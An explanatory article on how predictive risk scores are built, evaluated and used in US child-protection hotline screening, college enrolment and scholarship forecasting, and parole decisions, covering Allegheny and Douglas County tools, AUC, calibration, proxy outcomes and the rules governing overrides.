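# Risk scores in child protection, college admissions and parole: what they predict and how people use them

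## Three decisions and the forecasts used in them

A risk score is a number or band that ranks people by the estimated probability of some outcome. In the United States, child-protection agencies, colleges and parole boards all use such scores. Analysts produce them with predictive risk models, which are statistical models fitted to past records and applied to new cases. A caseworker, admissions officer or parole commissioner usually makes the decision after seeing the score with the rest of the file, and may depart from the score. Sociologists were already scoring prisoners for parole in the 1920s, before there were computers.

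### Screening a report of child abuse

A teacher, nurse, police officer or relative contacts a hotline with a worry about a child. Staff then decide whether to screen the report in, which sends it for an investigation or a milder response built around services. They screen out, and so close, reports that contain no allegation of abuse or neglect, give too little information to act on, or belong with another agency. US agencies received an estimated 4.365 million reports in the federal fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1% of them, down from 57.6% in 2017, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the annual federal statistics. By the end of the process, states had counted 532,228 children as victims.

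Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a score at the screening stage since August 2016. The county must investigate one legal class of report whatever the score. Screeners can decide whether to investigate the others, which cover matters such as neglect, truancy and parents' substance use, according to the county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). These made up 79% of all reports in 2017.

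Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes how the county screens calls about suspected child maltreatment. The screener checks the caller's account against official records, adds any other relevant members of the household, and looks up the names in a county data warehouse. Software then estimates, on a scale from 1 to 20, how likely a judge is to order the child removed from home within two years. The screener and a supervisor consider this score along with the allegation. The county makes more than 80 of these screening decisions a day.

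The software also sets a default for high and low scores, the action taken unless a person records a reason to depart from it. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the default is "screen in". If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the default is "screen out". A supervisor who chooses the other option makes an override, a decision that departs from what the score or its attached rule recommends. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the automatic screen-in flag 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018.

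Once staff screen a report in, it goes to an investigator, who never sees the score. If the child is unsafe, a caseworker sets out within two hours, according to PA 211's *Allegheny County Office of Children, Youth, and Families*, a page in a public directory of services. In Georgia, staff have up to five weekdays when a report indicates maltreatment but no threat to safety, according to the state Department of Human Services' *Assigned Response Time*. The investigation may end with no action, services for the family, or the child's removal from home.

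In Douglas County, Colorado, a team makes the screening decision. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of 41 team meetings about 207 reports. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about three on the family's history, four and a half on the new allegation, and three on a first discussion. The time per report ranged from one minute to 40. Teams with access to the score, which also forecasts removal within two years, were told to open it only after that first discussion.

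### Admitting, pursuing and funding a student

Most American colleges accept most of their applicants. According to Klasik (2025), in *College Admissions*, 21% of colleges fall in the three most competitive categories of a commercial rating, and those colleges enrol only 11% of students. Nearly all selective colleges use holistic review, in which readers judge the application as a whole, including academic and non-academic material, without a fixed formula. Each college weighs this material differently.

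Colleges decide whom to admit without knowing who will enrol. Brookings' *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education* reports that the average college's yield, the share of admitted applicants who enrol, fell by nearly 15 percentage points in a decade, to 33.7% in 2017. Most colleges depend on tuition, so a small class leaves them short of money. The forecast used in admissions is therefore enrolment likelihood, the estimated probability that an applicant will enrol if admitted.

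A college or its vendor fits the model to past applicants. The inputs include school grades, test scores, financial-aid forms, home location and signs of interest, such as attendance at recruitment events and the share of the college's emails the applicant reads. The college normally chooses whom to admit before the aid office divides the scholarship money. Admissions staff may also use the forecast to decide which applicants to spend more time on or send a higher-quality brochure.

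For scholarships, an aid officer can enter a larger award for one admitted student and see how much the predicted probability of enrolling rises. More commonly, staff test a whole plan, such as $5,000 for the bottom third of admitted students by grades and test scores, $10,000 for the middle third and $15,000 for the top third, and look at the class size and tuition income the model predicts. They have days or weeks to settle on a plan. After the offers go out, some families bargain before the students choose.

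Brookings notes that these forecasts are not very accurate for any one applicant, partly because 80% of applicants apply to three or more colleges. But over thousands of applicants, the unexpected arrivals and refusals largely cancel out, so a college can still use the forecasts to decide how many beds to prepare. A hotline screener can't rely on errors canceling out, because each call needs its own decision.

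### Releasing a prisoner on parole

A parole board decides whether an eligible prisoner may serve the rest of the sentence under supervision outside prison. Wang (2025), in *Parole in Perspective*, examined the 35 states where boards still have broad power to make this decision. Governors help appoint board members in 34 of those states. The boards have three to 21 seats, and small panels, often of two or three members, hear and vote on most cases. In Alabama, Georgia and Texas, applicants cannot attend a hearing.

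Parole hearings are much longer in some states than in others. In New York, more than 10,000 people a year go before the board, the average hearing lasts 15 minutes, and about 60% of applicants stay in prison (Porceng, 2023, *Demystifying the New York Parole Board’s Murky Decisions*). Often one commissioner reads the file on behalf of the panel and leads the questions (Stockler, 2021, *Inside New York’s Grueling Parole Application Process*). A former commissioner recalled that the files for the worst offences ran to hundreds of pages, and that members could end up relying on a cover sheet that drew on an investigation some 30 years old (The Marshall Project, 2022, *I Joined the Parole Board to Make a Difference*). A California hearing lasts two and a half hours on average, and the panel has a risk assessment by a forensic psychologist (California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation,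 *The Parole Hearing Process*).

The legal test for parole includes some form of prediction. Wang found that in 24 of the 35 states, applicants must show something close to a reasonable probability that they will obey the law. All 35 also require the board to consider the seriousness of the crime, the criminal record, or both. Most boards consult a risk score. According to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, New York commissioners must consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, along with prison conduct, release plans, victims' statements and many other factors. Risk scores usually predict rearrest, often within two years, or return to prison.

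In the latest figures Wang collected, parole boards released 76% of applicants in Wyoming and 4% in South Carolina, though states count hearings and grants differently. An applicant who is refused may wait up to two years for another hearing in New York and between three and 15 years in California. People released on parole must follow rules, and they can be sent back to prison for a new crime or for a violation as small as a missed curfew.

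### What makes these predictions open-ended

Each of these forecasts is an open-ended prediction about what a person will do or undergo over months or years, when the outcome is still unsettled and may depend on the decision itself. "Open-ended prediction" is a description, not a technical term. A radiologist looking for a tumour on a scan has a different kind of task, because the tumour is already either present or absent, a biopsy can check, and the radiologist's opinion does not affect whether it is there.

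No test on the day of a hotline call can show whether a judge will remove the child within the next two years. That depends on things that have not happened yet, such as a parent's relapse or a grandparent's offer of help, and on whether the agency investigates at all. Outcomes in college admissions and parole also depend on later events, including the decision itself. A bigger scholarship makes a student more likely to enrol, and a prisoner whom the board keeps in prison cannot commit a crime outside it.

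The one question the call raises about the present is whether somebody is harming the child now. The score does not estimate this, and the truth is hard to establish even afterwards. Child Welfare Monitor cites research that investigators' findings of abuse are often inaccurate, and that an initial report predicts later reports almost as well as a confirmed report does.

Modellers use a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for what the decision-maker cares about. Removal from home, for example, stands in for serious abuse. Allegheny's first model also predicted repeat reports to the hotline, but the county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. It is easy to confuse a proxy with what it stands for. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a page for the public, describes the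 score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts removal from home.

Rearrest has a similar weakness as a measure of reoffending. Many crimes lead to no arrest, and police also arrest people who have committed none, as The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* points out, so the forecast partly predicts what police will do. Enrolment is by far the most direct of the three measures, because the college wants to know who will enrol and its records show who did.

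### Reading a score

The base rate is the share of cases in which the outcome occurs. If 34 of every 100 admitted students enrol, the base rate is 34%. A student with a predicted probability of 40% is then slightly more likely than average to enrol.

People easily misread scores when they ignore the base rate, because even the highest score can mean a probability far below 100%. In Douglas County, a child with the maximum score of 20 had a 35% chance of placement outside the home within two years, and a child with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance. The federal courts use a pretrial tool with five risk levels. The Appeal reports that fewer than 20% of people at level five face a new charge while awaiting trial, though a judge might take that level to mean a probability of 80% or more.

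A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the rates at which the outcome occurs. The Douglas County model is well calibrated at the top of its scale if about 35 of every 100 children who score 20 go into care.

The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if one child is picked at random from those a court later removed from home and another from those no court removed, a model with an AUC of 0.75 gives the removed child the higher score three times in four.

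A model can have a good AUC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model leaves the AUC unchanged, because the order stays the same, but makes the probabilities too low. Giving every applicant the base rate of 34% matches the overall enrolment rate, but the AUC is 0.5 because the predictions don't distinguish one applicant from another.

### Burgess, Sarbin and Meehl

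The sociologist Ernest Burgess published the best-known early parole score in 1928. Using the records of men paroled in Illinois, he grouped the men by facts such as their work history and calculated how often each group violated parole. A man earned one point for each group he belonged to whose violation rate was below the overall rate. The violation rate fell steadily as the total score rose. Critics objected almost immediately that Burgess had given every fact the same weight, regardless of how well it predicted violations.

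In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of incoming freshmen's grades with those of a linear equation. The equation used two variables, an aptitude test score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both, along with interviews and other information, but did no better than the equation. Grove and Meehl use the study to illustrate the difference between a formal method, which reaches a probability by equation or table, and an informal one, which a person carries out "in the head".

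The psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison between clinicians and statistical rules famous in a 1954 book that reviewed about 20 studies. In nearly every study the rule did as well as the clinicians or better, although many psychologists had expected experienced clinicians to improve on it. Later researchers found the same when predicting other outcomes, including bankruptcy, longevity and parole violation. In 1966 Jack Sawyer reviewed studies in which clinicians had access to the statistical prediction, and found that the rule alone still predicted better.

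The main reason is that a formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, whereas one person may judge two identical files differently on different days, and that variation is pure error. The formula's weights also usually come from known outcomes in many past cases. A counsellor or commissioner seldom learns how most cases turned out, and so has little chance to find out which details matter. Meehl did allow for exceptions, such as a rule that correctly predicts each week that a certain man will go to the cinema, which anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore. Sawyer's result suggests that clinicians made exceptions too often, and that these lost more accuracy than they gained.

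These comparisons measured average accuracy, which leaves out much of what happens in a hotline office or a parole hearing. A correlation with later grades treats errors in either direction alike, but a screener cannot, because closing a report on a child in danger and investigating a safe family do different kinds of harm. A correct forecast that a child will be removed from home also does not show that an investigation would help the child. The records were incomplete as well. Burgess could count violations only among men the authorities had chosen to release, so he could not observe how the others would have behaved.

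## How the scores are made and how well they predict

Burgess gave a prisoner one point for each favourable fact. Modern predictive risk models are also based on old cases, but software calculates how much weight to give each fact and may choose from hundreds of facts. People still decide which old cases to use, which recorded event to predict, and how to show the result to a caseworker or parole commissioner.

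Analysts have to check a model's predictions on cases that weren't used to build it, because a model with hundreds of inputs can pick up accidental patterns in the old cases that will never recur. They fit the model to one part of the records, called the training set, and then compare its predictions with what happened in the rest, called the test set.

### Allegheny County's screening tool

The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) drew on nearly 77,000 reports and 800 pieces of information, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. A second version replaced it in late 2018, and the department's 2019 methodology report explains how a research team built it.

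The team began with 82,211 entries, one for each child on each report, from April 2010 to July 2014. They followed every child until the end of July 2016, which allowed at least two years for a removal to happen. They then kept only the 45,801 entries in which the county had investigated, because the model is meant to predict what happens after a report is screened in. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the prediction as the risk of removal if the report is screened in. The training data therefore left out the reports screeners had closed. This is known as the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions leave outcomes missing.

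Each entry had 451 possible predictors, drawn from child-protection, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioural-health and birth records. Many covered parents, other children and the alleged perpetrator as well as the child. They included the number of reports about the child in the past 90 days, the months a parent spent in the county jail in the past year, and whether the mother smoked before the pregnancy. The team dropped welfare-benefit records, which the first version had used, because the newer data no longer matched the old records. They added the type of allegation, partly because leaving it out may have made the first version less believable to screeners.

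The team chose a method called the lasso, a form of logistic regression. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here each x is an input, such as the number of earlier reports, and each b is its weight. Ordinary logistic regression picks the weights that best fit the training set and gives every input a weight, even the useless ones. The lasso adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, which sets an input's weight to exactly zero unless the input improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. In Allegheny, 126 of the 451 inputs kept a nonzero weight. The lasso reached an AUC of 0.76 on the test set, while ordinary logistic regression reached only 0.64, probably because it fitted too much of the noise in the training set.

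The team turned probabilities into scores by ranking the entries and cutting them into 20 equal groups, so a child who scores 20 is in the top 5% for predicted risk. Each report takes the highest score of any child on it, so high scores are more common among reports than among children. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of child entries, but 24% of reports met the conditions for the high-risk default when the second version was introduced. For those reports, the screen showed a "high-risk protocol" message instead of a number. Another 4% showed a low-risk message, and the county has since widened that group. The remaining 72% showed the score on a bar running from green to red.

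The test set held 13,577 entries. The AUC of 0.76 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.748 to 0.771, and the model ranked Black children slightly less well (0.744) than other children (0.774). The first version had a published AUC of 0.77 to 0.78, but the researchers later acknowledged that this was too high. They had sometimes put one sibling in the training set and another in the test set, so the model was tested partly on families it had been trained on. For the second version, they kept all the children on a report in the same set.

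About 55% of the test cases with a score of 20 ended in placement outside the home within two years, against roughly 18% of all the investigated cases. The county cares most about the high-risk flag, and the rates it published can be turned into counts for 1,000 typical reports:

| | A child placed within two years | No child placed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged high-risk | 113 | 125 | 238 |
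| Not flagged | 98 | 664 | 762 |
| Total | 211 | 789 | 1,000 |

The flag catches a little over half of the reports that lead to a placement. Slightly more than half of the flagged reports do not lead to one. (These counts use the methodology report's table, which gives a placement rate of 47.6% among flagged reports. Its text gives about 43%.)

Because removal is only a proxy for harm, the researchers checked the scores against records from the children's hospital in Pittsburgh. The odds that a child visited the hospital for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports. This ratio was 1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for other children. The researchers also looked at cancer, which maltreatment should not cause, and found no clear link across all children. Among non-Black children, though, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk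 report, close to the 1.89 for injuries. Some of the injury result may therefore reflect which families use the hospital, or how well the records match up.

### Douglas County's tool and a score of 20

The same research centre built the Douglas County Decision Aide. In *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) started with 221,519 entries from the Denver area and Larimer County between January 2015 and September 2016, again with one entry per child per report. They considered four outcomes to predict and chose removal from home within 24 months. They dropped 41 inputs related to race, which left 460.

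Of those 460 inputs, 218 describe the family's use of public benefits, including payments, denials and sanctions. Another 155 cover earlier contact with child protection and juvenile justice. Only 26 concern the current report, and most of those are counts of the people named in it. Trainers told staff that the score did not reflect the new allegation at all. A team discussing a worrying call is therefore using largely different information from that behind the score, which summarises the family's past.

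The researchers tried three methods on a test set of 66,716 entries. XGBoost, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the last, predicted best, but the researchers chose the lasso because it was easier to install and interpret. They set the 20 score bands using the whole Denver area. Douglas County's families are typically at lower risk, so its staff see more low scores than high ones. The state matches its records overnight, so the score arrives a day after the call and staff cannot use it in emergencies.

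The team's screen, which Eiermann and colleagues reproduce, shows the score on a dial beside a chart of the placement rate at every score. About 35% of children with the top score, 20, are placed outside the home within 24 months. If the team had read a score of 20 as "this child will be removed", it would have been wrong about nearly two children in three.

Ignoring the score would also be a mistake, because a child who scores 20 has at least seven times the risk of one who scores below 9. But the score cannot separate the 35 from the 65. To sort them further, the team has to use the allegation, the caller and whatever else it can find out. The meaning of a 20 also varies by place. In Allegheny's test data, children who scored 20 had a placement rate of about 55%.

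The researchers argued for the tool by scoring old reports. Staff had screened in 46% of the children with a score of 1, and only 0.3% of those went into care within two years. They had screened out more than 40% of the children with a score of 20, and 27% of those were reported again and went into care within two years. These figures suggest that staff had missed useful information in the records, though most of the screened-out children with a score of 20 did not go into care after a later report.

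The researchers also looked at 432 children who later suffered severe maltreatment, including some who died or nearly died. About 27% of them had scored 19 or 20, the top two scores, on an earlier report. If the score were useless, the share would be near 10%, or somewhat more because the researchers used the highest score for children with several reports. For deaths and near-deaths alone, children who had scored 17 or more had 3.9 times the risk of the rest. The ratio was 1.4 for Black children, but there were too few cases to show whether that difference was real.

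### Parole scores in Pennsylvania, Louisiana and California

Pennsylvania's parole board uses a different type of model. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) describes forecasts that put each prisoner in one of three categories: arrest for a violent crime, arrest for another crime, or no arrest. The work began in 2010, after men on parole killed two police officers and the governor ordered a review. Berk's team compared several methods and found a random forest worked best.

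A random forest is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether a man was under 20 at his first arrest and then whether he has more than three misconduct reports in prison. The computer builds each tree from a different random sample of past cases and considers only a few randomly chosen inputs at each step. Each tree assigns the person to a category, and the forecast is the category assigned by the most trees. The information on each prisoner included age, prior arrests and convictions, prison conduct and work, an intelligence score, and the result of the Level of Service Inventory, a widely used questionnaire about risks and needs. Once the model included this information, adding the crime that had put the person in prison did not usefully improve the forecasts. Many board members found this hard to accept.

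Board members saw the forecast with a label of low, medium or high reliability. The label measures how consistently the algorithm reaches the same forecast despite its built-in randomness, and this consistency depends on how the trees vote. If 38% of trees vote for no arrest, 35% for a non-violent arrest and 27% for a violent one, the forecast is "no arrest" with low reliability. The label is easy to misread as the probability that the forecast will come true. Even high reliability, which means a value above 0.5, is not that probability, because all the trees learn from the same records and can agree on a wrong forecast.

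Within two years, police had arrested 58% of the people released after their first hearing. Berk projected from test data that the figure would have been about 27% if the board had released only people who were forecast not to be arrested. That is a large difference, but more than a quarter of the people in this safest category were still arrested. The 58% is somewhat uncertain, because in a later analysis in the same paper, the arrest rate for people under supervision just before the forecasts were introduced was about a third. The two figures seem to rest on different groups or definitions.

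Louisiana uses a tool called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). Researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built it from 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from the state's prisons, according to *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an LSU news article. The state has scored every prisoner's risk and needs since 2018, and it later barred some from parole because of their risk scores. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the inputs include past convictions, age at first arrest and work history before prison, which a prisoner can do little to change. The results put people into low, moderate and high bands.

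LSU says TIGER is "at least 80%" accurate, compared with 62% for the 13-question form it replaced. The 80% figure is hard to judge without knowing the test sample and the base rate. The article reports that 42% of people on parole returned to prison within five years. If TIGER predicts that outcome, forecasting "no return" for everyone would be right 58% of the time, and 80% is a real improvement. But forecasting "no" for everyone would also be 80% accurate if TIGER predicts something that happens to only one person in five. In the same records, none of the people released after a conviction for second-degree murder had gone back to prison, which is consistent with Pennsylvania's experience.

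California uses a simpler system, the California Static Risk Assessment, which dates from 2009. It has 22 items on criminal history and demographics and needs no interview, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA)*. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) includes it in the annual list, now required by state law, of automated systems that affect important decisions about people. A program reads the person's record of arrests and prosecutions from the state Department of Justice, combines age, gender, felony and misdemeanour convictions, and violations of sentences or supervision, and produces a level from 1 (low) to 5 (high risk of violence).

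The level is meant to predict a felony arrest within three years of release to parole. Prison staff use it mainly to assign places on education and training programmes and to decide how closely to supervise people after release. A level of 5 keeps a prisoner out of the community re-entry programmes and leads to "High Control" supervision. Someone who thinks an automated score is wrong must appeal to the county that reported the criminal history, because the prison department cannot change the score.

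The inventory does not give an AUC or the arrest rate at each level. Under the heading of accuracy, the California Department of Technology describes how the prison department and the University of California, Irvine, separately run the scoring program and check that the output is right. This can find programming errors, but measuring how often people at level 5 are arrested would require comparing old scores with later arrests.

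### Predicting who will enrol

Colleges rarely publish their enrolment models, but *Evaluating Machine Learning Techniques for Enrollment Prediction in Higher Education* (Klauth, 2026), published by the American Association of Collegiate Registrars and Admissions Officers (AACRAO), gives the details of a comparison at a small private university. Klauth used records of 8,594 students admitted between 2018 and 2024, fitting four types of model to the classes of 2018 to 2023 and testing them on the 1,248 students admitted in 2024. Testing on a later year is sensible because a college has to predict a class it has not yet seen.

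The 23 inputs included school grades, financial need, distance from home, race, whether the student had visited campus, and the number of emails and text messages the university had sent. In the logistic regression, a student who had visited campus had about seven times the odds of enrolling as a similar student who had not. Students with higher grades were less likely to enroll, presumably because they had other offers.

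All four models reached an AUC of about 0.97, far above anything in child protection. The random forest had the highest accuracy, at 94%. It predicted that 315 students would enrol, and 247 of them did. It missed only 11 of the 258 who came. But its total was 22% too high, so a college that hired staff and prepared beds for 315 students would have planned for 57 too many. Logistic regression predicted 283, which was about 10% too high.

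The 0.97 probably overstates how well the university could have predicted enrolment when it needed to. One input records that a student is "no longer interested", which applied to 36% of the students who stayed away and almost none of those who enrolled. For many students, this input records the decision that the score is supposed to predict. The message counts may have a similar problem. Enrolled students had received an average of 26 personal texts and the others eight, but staff have more reason to text a student who is already making plans to come. Klauth does not say when these entries were made. An aid office that has to divide its scholarship money in March cannot use a refusal that arrives in May, so a fair test would include only what the university knew in March.

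### What an AUC hides in a single case

The AUC is the most common measure of how well these models predict, and it is useful for comparing two models on the same cases. For pairs of children in which a court will remove one and not the other, it measures how often the model gives the higher score to the child who will be removed. A screener, however, has only one report and needs to know how likely removal is for that child, which the AUC doesn't show.

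The AUC alone is not enough to calculate that probability, because it does not depend on the base rate. In the table for Allegheny, the flag catches 54% of the reports that lead to a placement and wrongly flags 16% of those that do not. About 48 of every 100 flagged reports lead to a placement, because placements are fairly common among investigated families, at 21% of reports. If the county used an equally good flag for an outcome with a base rate of 5%, only about 15 of every 100 flags would be right. At a base rate of 1%, only about three would be right, even though the AUC could be the same in all three cases.

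An AUC also averages over easy and hard comparisons. A model can easily rank a baby whose brothers are already in foster care above a teenager whom a school has reported once for truancy, and every such pair it ranks correctly raises its AUC. Experienced screeners mostly need help with reports in the middle rather than with these easy comparisons, and in the middle the scores are close together and the model's ranking is least dependable.

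Simple accuracy, the percentage of correct predictions, can mislead even more. If Allegheny treated its flag as a yes-or-no forecast, it would be right about 777 of the 1,000 reports in the table, fewer than the 789 it would get right by flagging nobody. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) found an extreme case at an agency in the Midwest that works to return children to their parents. Their best model using scores from a standard parenting questionnaire was 86.4% accurate at predicting whether a child would go home. But it identified only 16.7% of the cases in which the child did not, the ones the agency most needed to foresee. The questionnaire data covered just 145 families, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between them is large.

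### Equally good models, different families

Equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, which is called predictive multiplicity. Choosing the model with the best AUC therefore does not settle who gets a high score. Scores differ because many combinations of inputs fit past data about equally well. For example, one model may give more weight to a parent's time in jail and another to the number of earlier reports. Their scores will be similar for a family with both but differ for a family with only one.

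The Allegheny team compared models when choosing a method. On the test set, the lasso had an AUC of 0.760, a random forest 0.763 and XGBoost 0.758, differences too small to matter. But the Allegheny County Department of Human Services notes that the models identified different families as high-risk. The lasso flagged 23.8% of reports and XGBoost 26.2%, so XGBoost flagged at least 24 reports in every 1,000 that the lasso did not. The two models probably disagreed on more reports than that, since the lasso could also have flagged some that XGBoost did not.

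In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured how often models of nearly equal accuracy disagree about the same person in criminal justice. Using public data on people scored with COMPAS in Florida, they searched for simple models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best. One of these models reversed the best model's prediction for 17% of people. In total, 44% of people could receive either prediction, depending on which of the near-best models an agency picked.

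The choice between models that predict about equally well matters most for people near a cut-off. Allegheny chose the lasso partly because its weights are easier to check and repair than hundreds of linked trees. That is a good reason for a county to prefer a model, but it has nothing to do with any particular family. A parent whose report was flagged as high-risk only because of that choice could fairly ask why it should count against them. An agency could at least run several such models on the same cases to find out how many of its flags depend on the choice.

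### How far such outcomes can be predicted

The Fragile Families Challenge tested on a large scale whether more data and better algorithms would remove most of these errors. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The data came from a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers received nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family was evicted, and whether the household was short of money for basic needs.

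The challenge drew 160 teams, and many used advanced machine learning. The organisers gave them the true outcomes for half the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. They measured accuracy with R², which is 0 if the predictions are no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 if they are perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four inputs (three facts about the mother and an earlier measure of the outcome) did almost as well.

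R² and AUC use different scales, so these results can't be compared directly with an AUC of 0.76. That AUC corresponds to an R² of about 0.14 if one child in five is removed and the scores of children who are removed and children who are not both follow bell curves of the same width. Under these assumptions, the child-protection models are in the same range as the better results from the challenge.

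To find out why the predictions had been so poor, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length and broke the prediction errors down mathematically for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). Some error comes from learning the model, because there are too few families to work out how thousands of variables combine or because the model has the wrong form. More families and better methods can reduce that part. No algorithm can remove the rest using the same data, because it comes from events after the last survey, factors that no question covered, and factors that were measured badly.

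A caseworker or parole commissioner may know some of what the records leave out, which is the best argument for keeping a person in the decision. But the older comparisons of clinicians and formulas showed that people do not always use extra information well.

The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Department of Justice, ran a similar contest for parole in 2021. It released records on about 26,000 people who had left prison on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Entrants estimated each person's probability of arrest in the first, second and third years after release. The judges used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting an arrest as 1 and no arrest as 0, so lower scores are better. About 29% of people were arrested in the first year, so predicting 0.29 for everyone would have scored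 about 0.21 for that year. The winners' scores were lower, but not dramatically.

The contest also had prizes for fairness, with a score that penalised a model if it made more false predictions of arrest for Black people than for white people, or the reverse. A prediction of arrest meant any probability of at least 50%. George Mohler and Michael Porter showed in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge* (2021) that an entrant could avoid the penalty by lowering every probability of 50% or more to just under 50%. The model would then predict no arrests, and so make no false predictions of arrest. This reduced accuracy only slightly, because even good models gave few people a probability far above 50% for the first year.

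### Scores that go out of date

All these models rely on the assumption that the future will resemble the years in the training set. Erika Montana, Daniel Nagin, Roland Neil and Robert Sampson tested that assumption in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023). They used arrest records from 1995 to 2020 to follow several groups of Chicago children born in different years. Arrests fell sharply over that period. They trained models on the older groups to predict arrest between ages 17 and 24, then applied them to the younger groups.

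The models consistently predicted too many arrests for the younger people. This happened with every type of model and set of inputs tested, for every racial group, and among those at the highest risk. Two people with the same history could have quite different chances of arrest because one was born a decade later. An agency might not notice the overprediction from the AUC, which can stay high while calibration gets worse.

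The tools above show signs of the same problem. In Klauth's data, about 24% of admitted students enrolled in the training years and 21% in the test year, which helps to explain why every model predicted too many enrollments. The second Allegheny model went into use in late 2018 but was built from reports from 2010 to 2014. California's assessment dates from 2009, though researchers have since revalidated its scoring program. In child protection, agencies also complicate prediction by changing their own practice. If a county decides to remove fewer children, a score of 20 will mean a lower probability of removal even if families' circumstances have not changed.

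Agencies can refit a model with newer records, and the researchers in Douglas County set up automatic checks for sudden changes in the data. But agencies cannot use last year's cases. If a model predicts removal within two years, the agency has to wait two years to learn what happened to each child, and California has to wait three to learn about arrests. So even a new score is based on people who entered the system several years ago.

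## What laws and agency rules let a score do

Laws and agency rules determine how much a risk score can affect a decision. Some rules let staff ignore the score. Others require them to look at it, get permission before departing from it, or write down their reasons. In Louisiana, a score can rule out parole for a prisoner before the parole board sees the case.

### Scores that staff may consult

Colleges have the most freedom. No federal law requires an American college to use or follow an enrolment forecast, and a college can change its practice from one year to the next.

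Colleges have said more publicly about a newer use of software, reading applications. Virginia Tech announced in 2025 that an AI model would replace one of the two people who scored each applicant's short essays. A second person reads the essays if the model's score and the first person's differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. The university says that AI does not make admission decisions.

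Syracuse University has made a similar promise, according to Higher Ed Dive. Its dean of admissions, Denny Nicholson, said that a member of the admissions team makes every decision. The university's software converts grades to a common scale, gathers information about the applicant's high school and drafts a short summary. Admissions readers can also ask it questions about the file. Georgia Tech and the University of Pennsylvania also say that people decide. Officials from Rice, Michigan and Georgia told a conference that their universities do not use AI to review applications.

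These promises specify who makes the final decision, but not how much of the original file that person reads. Someone with a few minutes for each application may rely heavily on a summary. The promises also cover only transcripts and essays, not forecasts of who will enrol, which can affect how much scholarship money a college offers.

Edith Cowan University in Australia receives about 70,000 applications a year. Its system compares each applicant's documents with the published entry requirements and recommends an outcome, which a member of staff can review. iTnews quotes the director of student administration, Peter Corbett, as "reasonably confident" that a person need not check every case. He would like the system to make offers automatically, with staff still handling some complex applications. Most of this work is checking existing facts, such as whether the applicant has the required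 grades, which is easier to automate than forecasting. The stated aim also covers only offers, so much of the harm from a mistaken automatic decision would fall on the university rather than on an applicant wrongly refused.

### Scores that staff must look at

An agency can require staff to look at a score without telling them what to do about it. New York's parole commissioners must consider COMPAS scores, but the scores do not decide the case. Allegheny County's screeners must also run its tool, but a score in the middle of the range does not set a default decision.

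A compulsory score at least puts a summary of the county's records on a family in front of every screener. Before August 2016, Allegheny's screeners could search those records, but the county had no way to confirm that they had. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022, two of whom built the tool), an earlier version of their 2026 study, adds that screeners had little guidance on how to use what they found.

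Louisiana's parole board also lets the panel treat the score as advice at a hearing. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *Parole Decisions* (2024) lists eight matters for the panel to consider, including the crime, prison conduct, the applicant's plans for life after release and the risk assessment. Under this policy, the guidelines never compel the panel to grant or refuse parole. Since August 2024, however, a prisoner has needed a low score to get a hearing.

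### Defaults and written reasons

Allegheny County sets defaults for high and low scores, but the high-score default is harder to override. A screener needs a supervisor's explicit approval to close a report flagged as high-risk, but needs no special approval to investigate a report with the low-risk message. This difference helps the county avoid missing a child in danger, but it also leads to more investigations of safe families.

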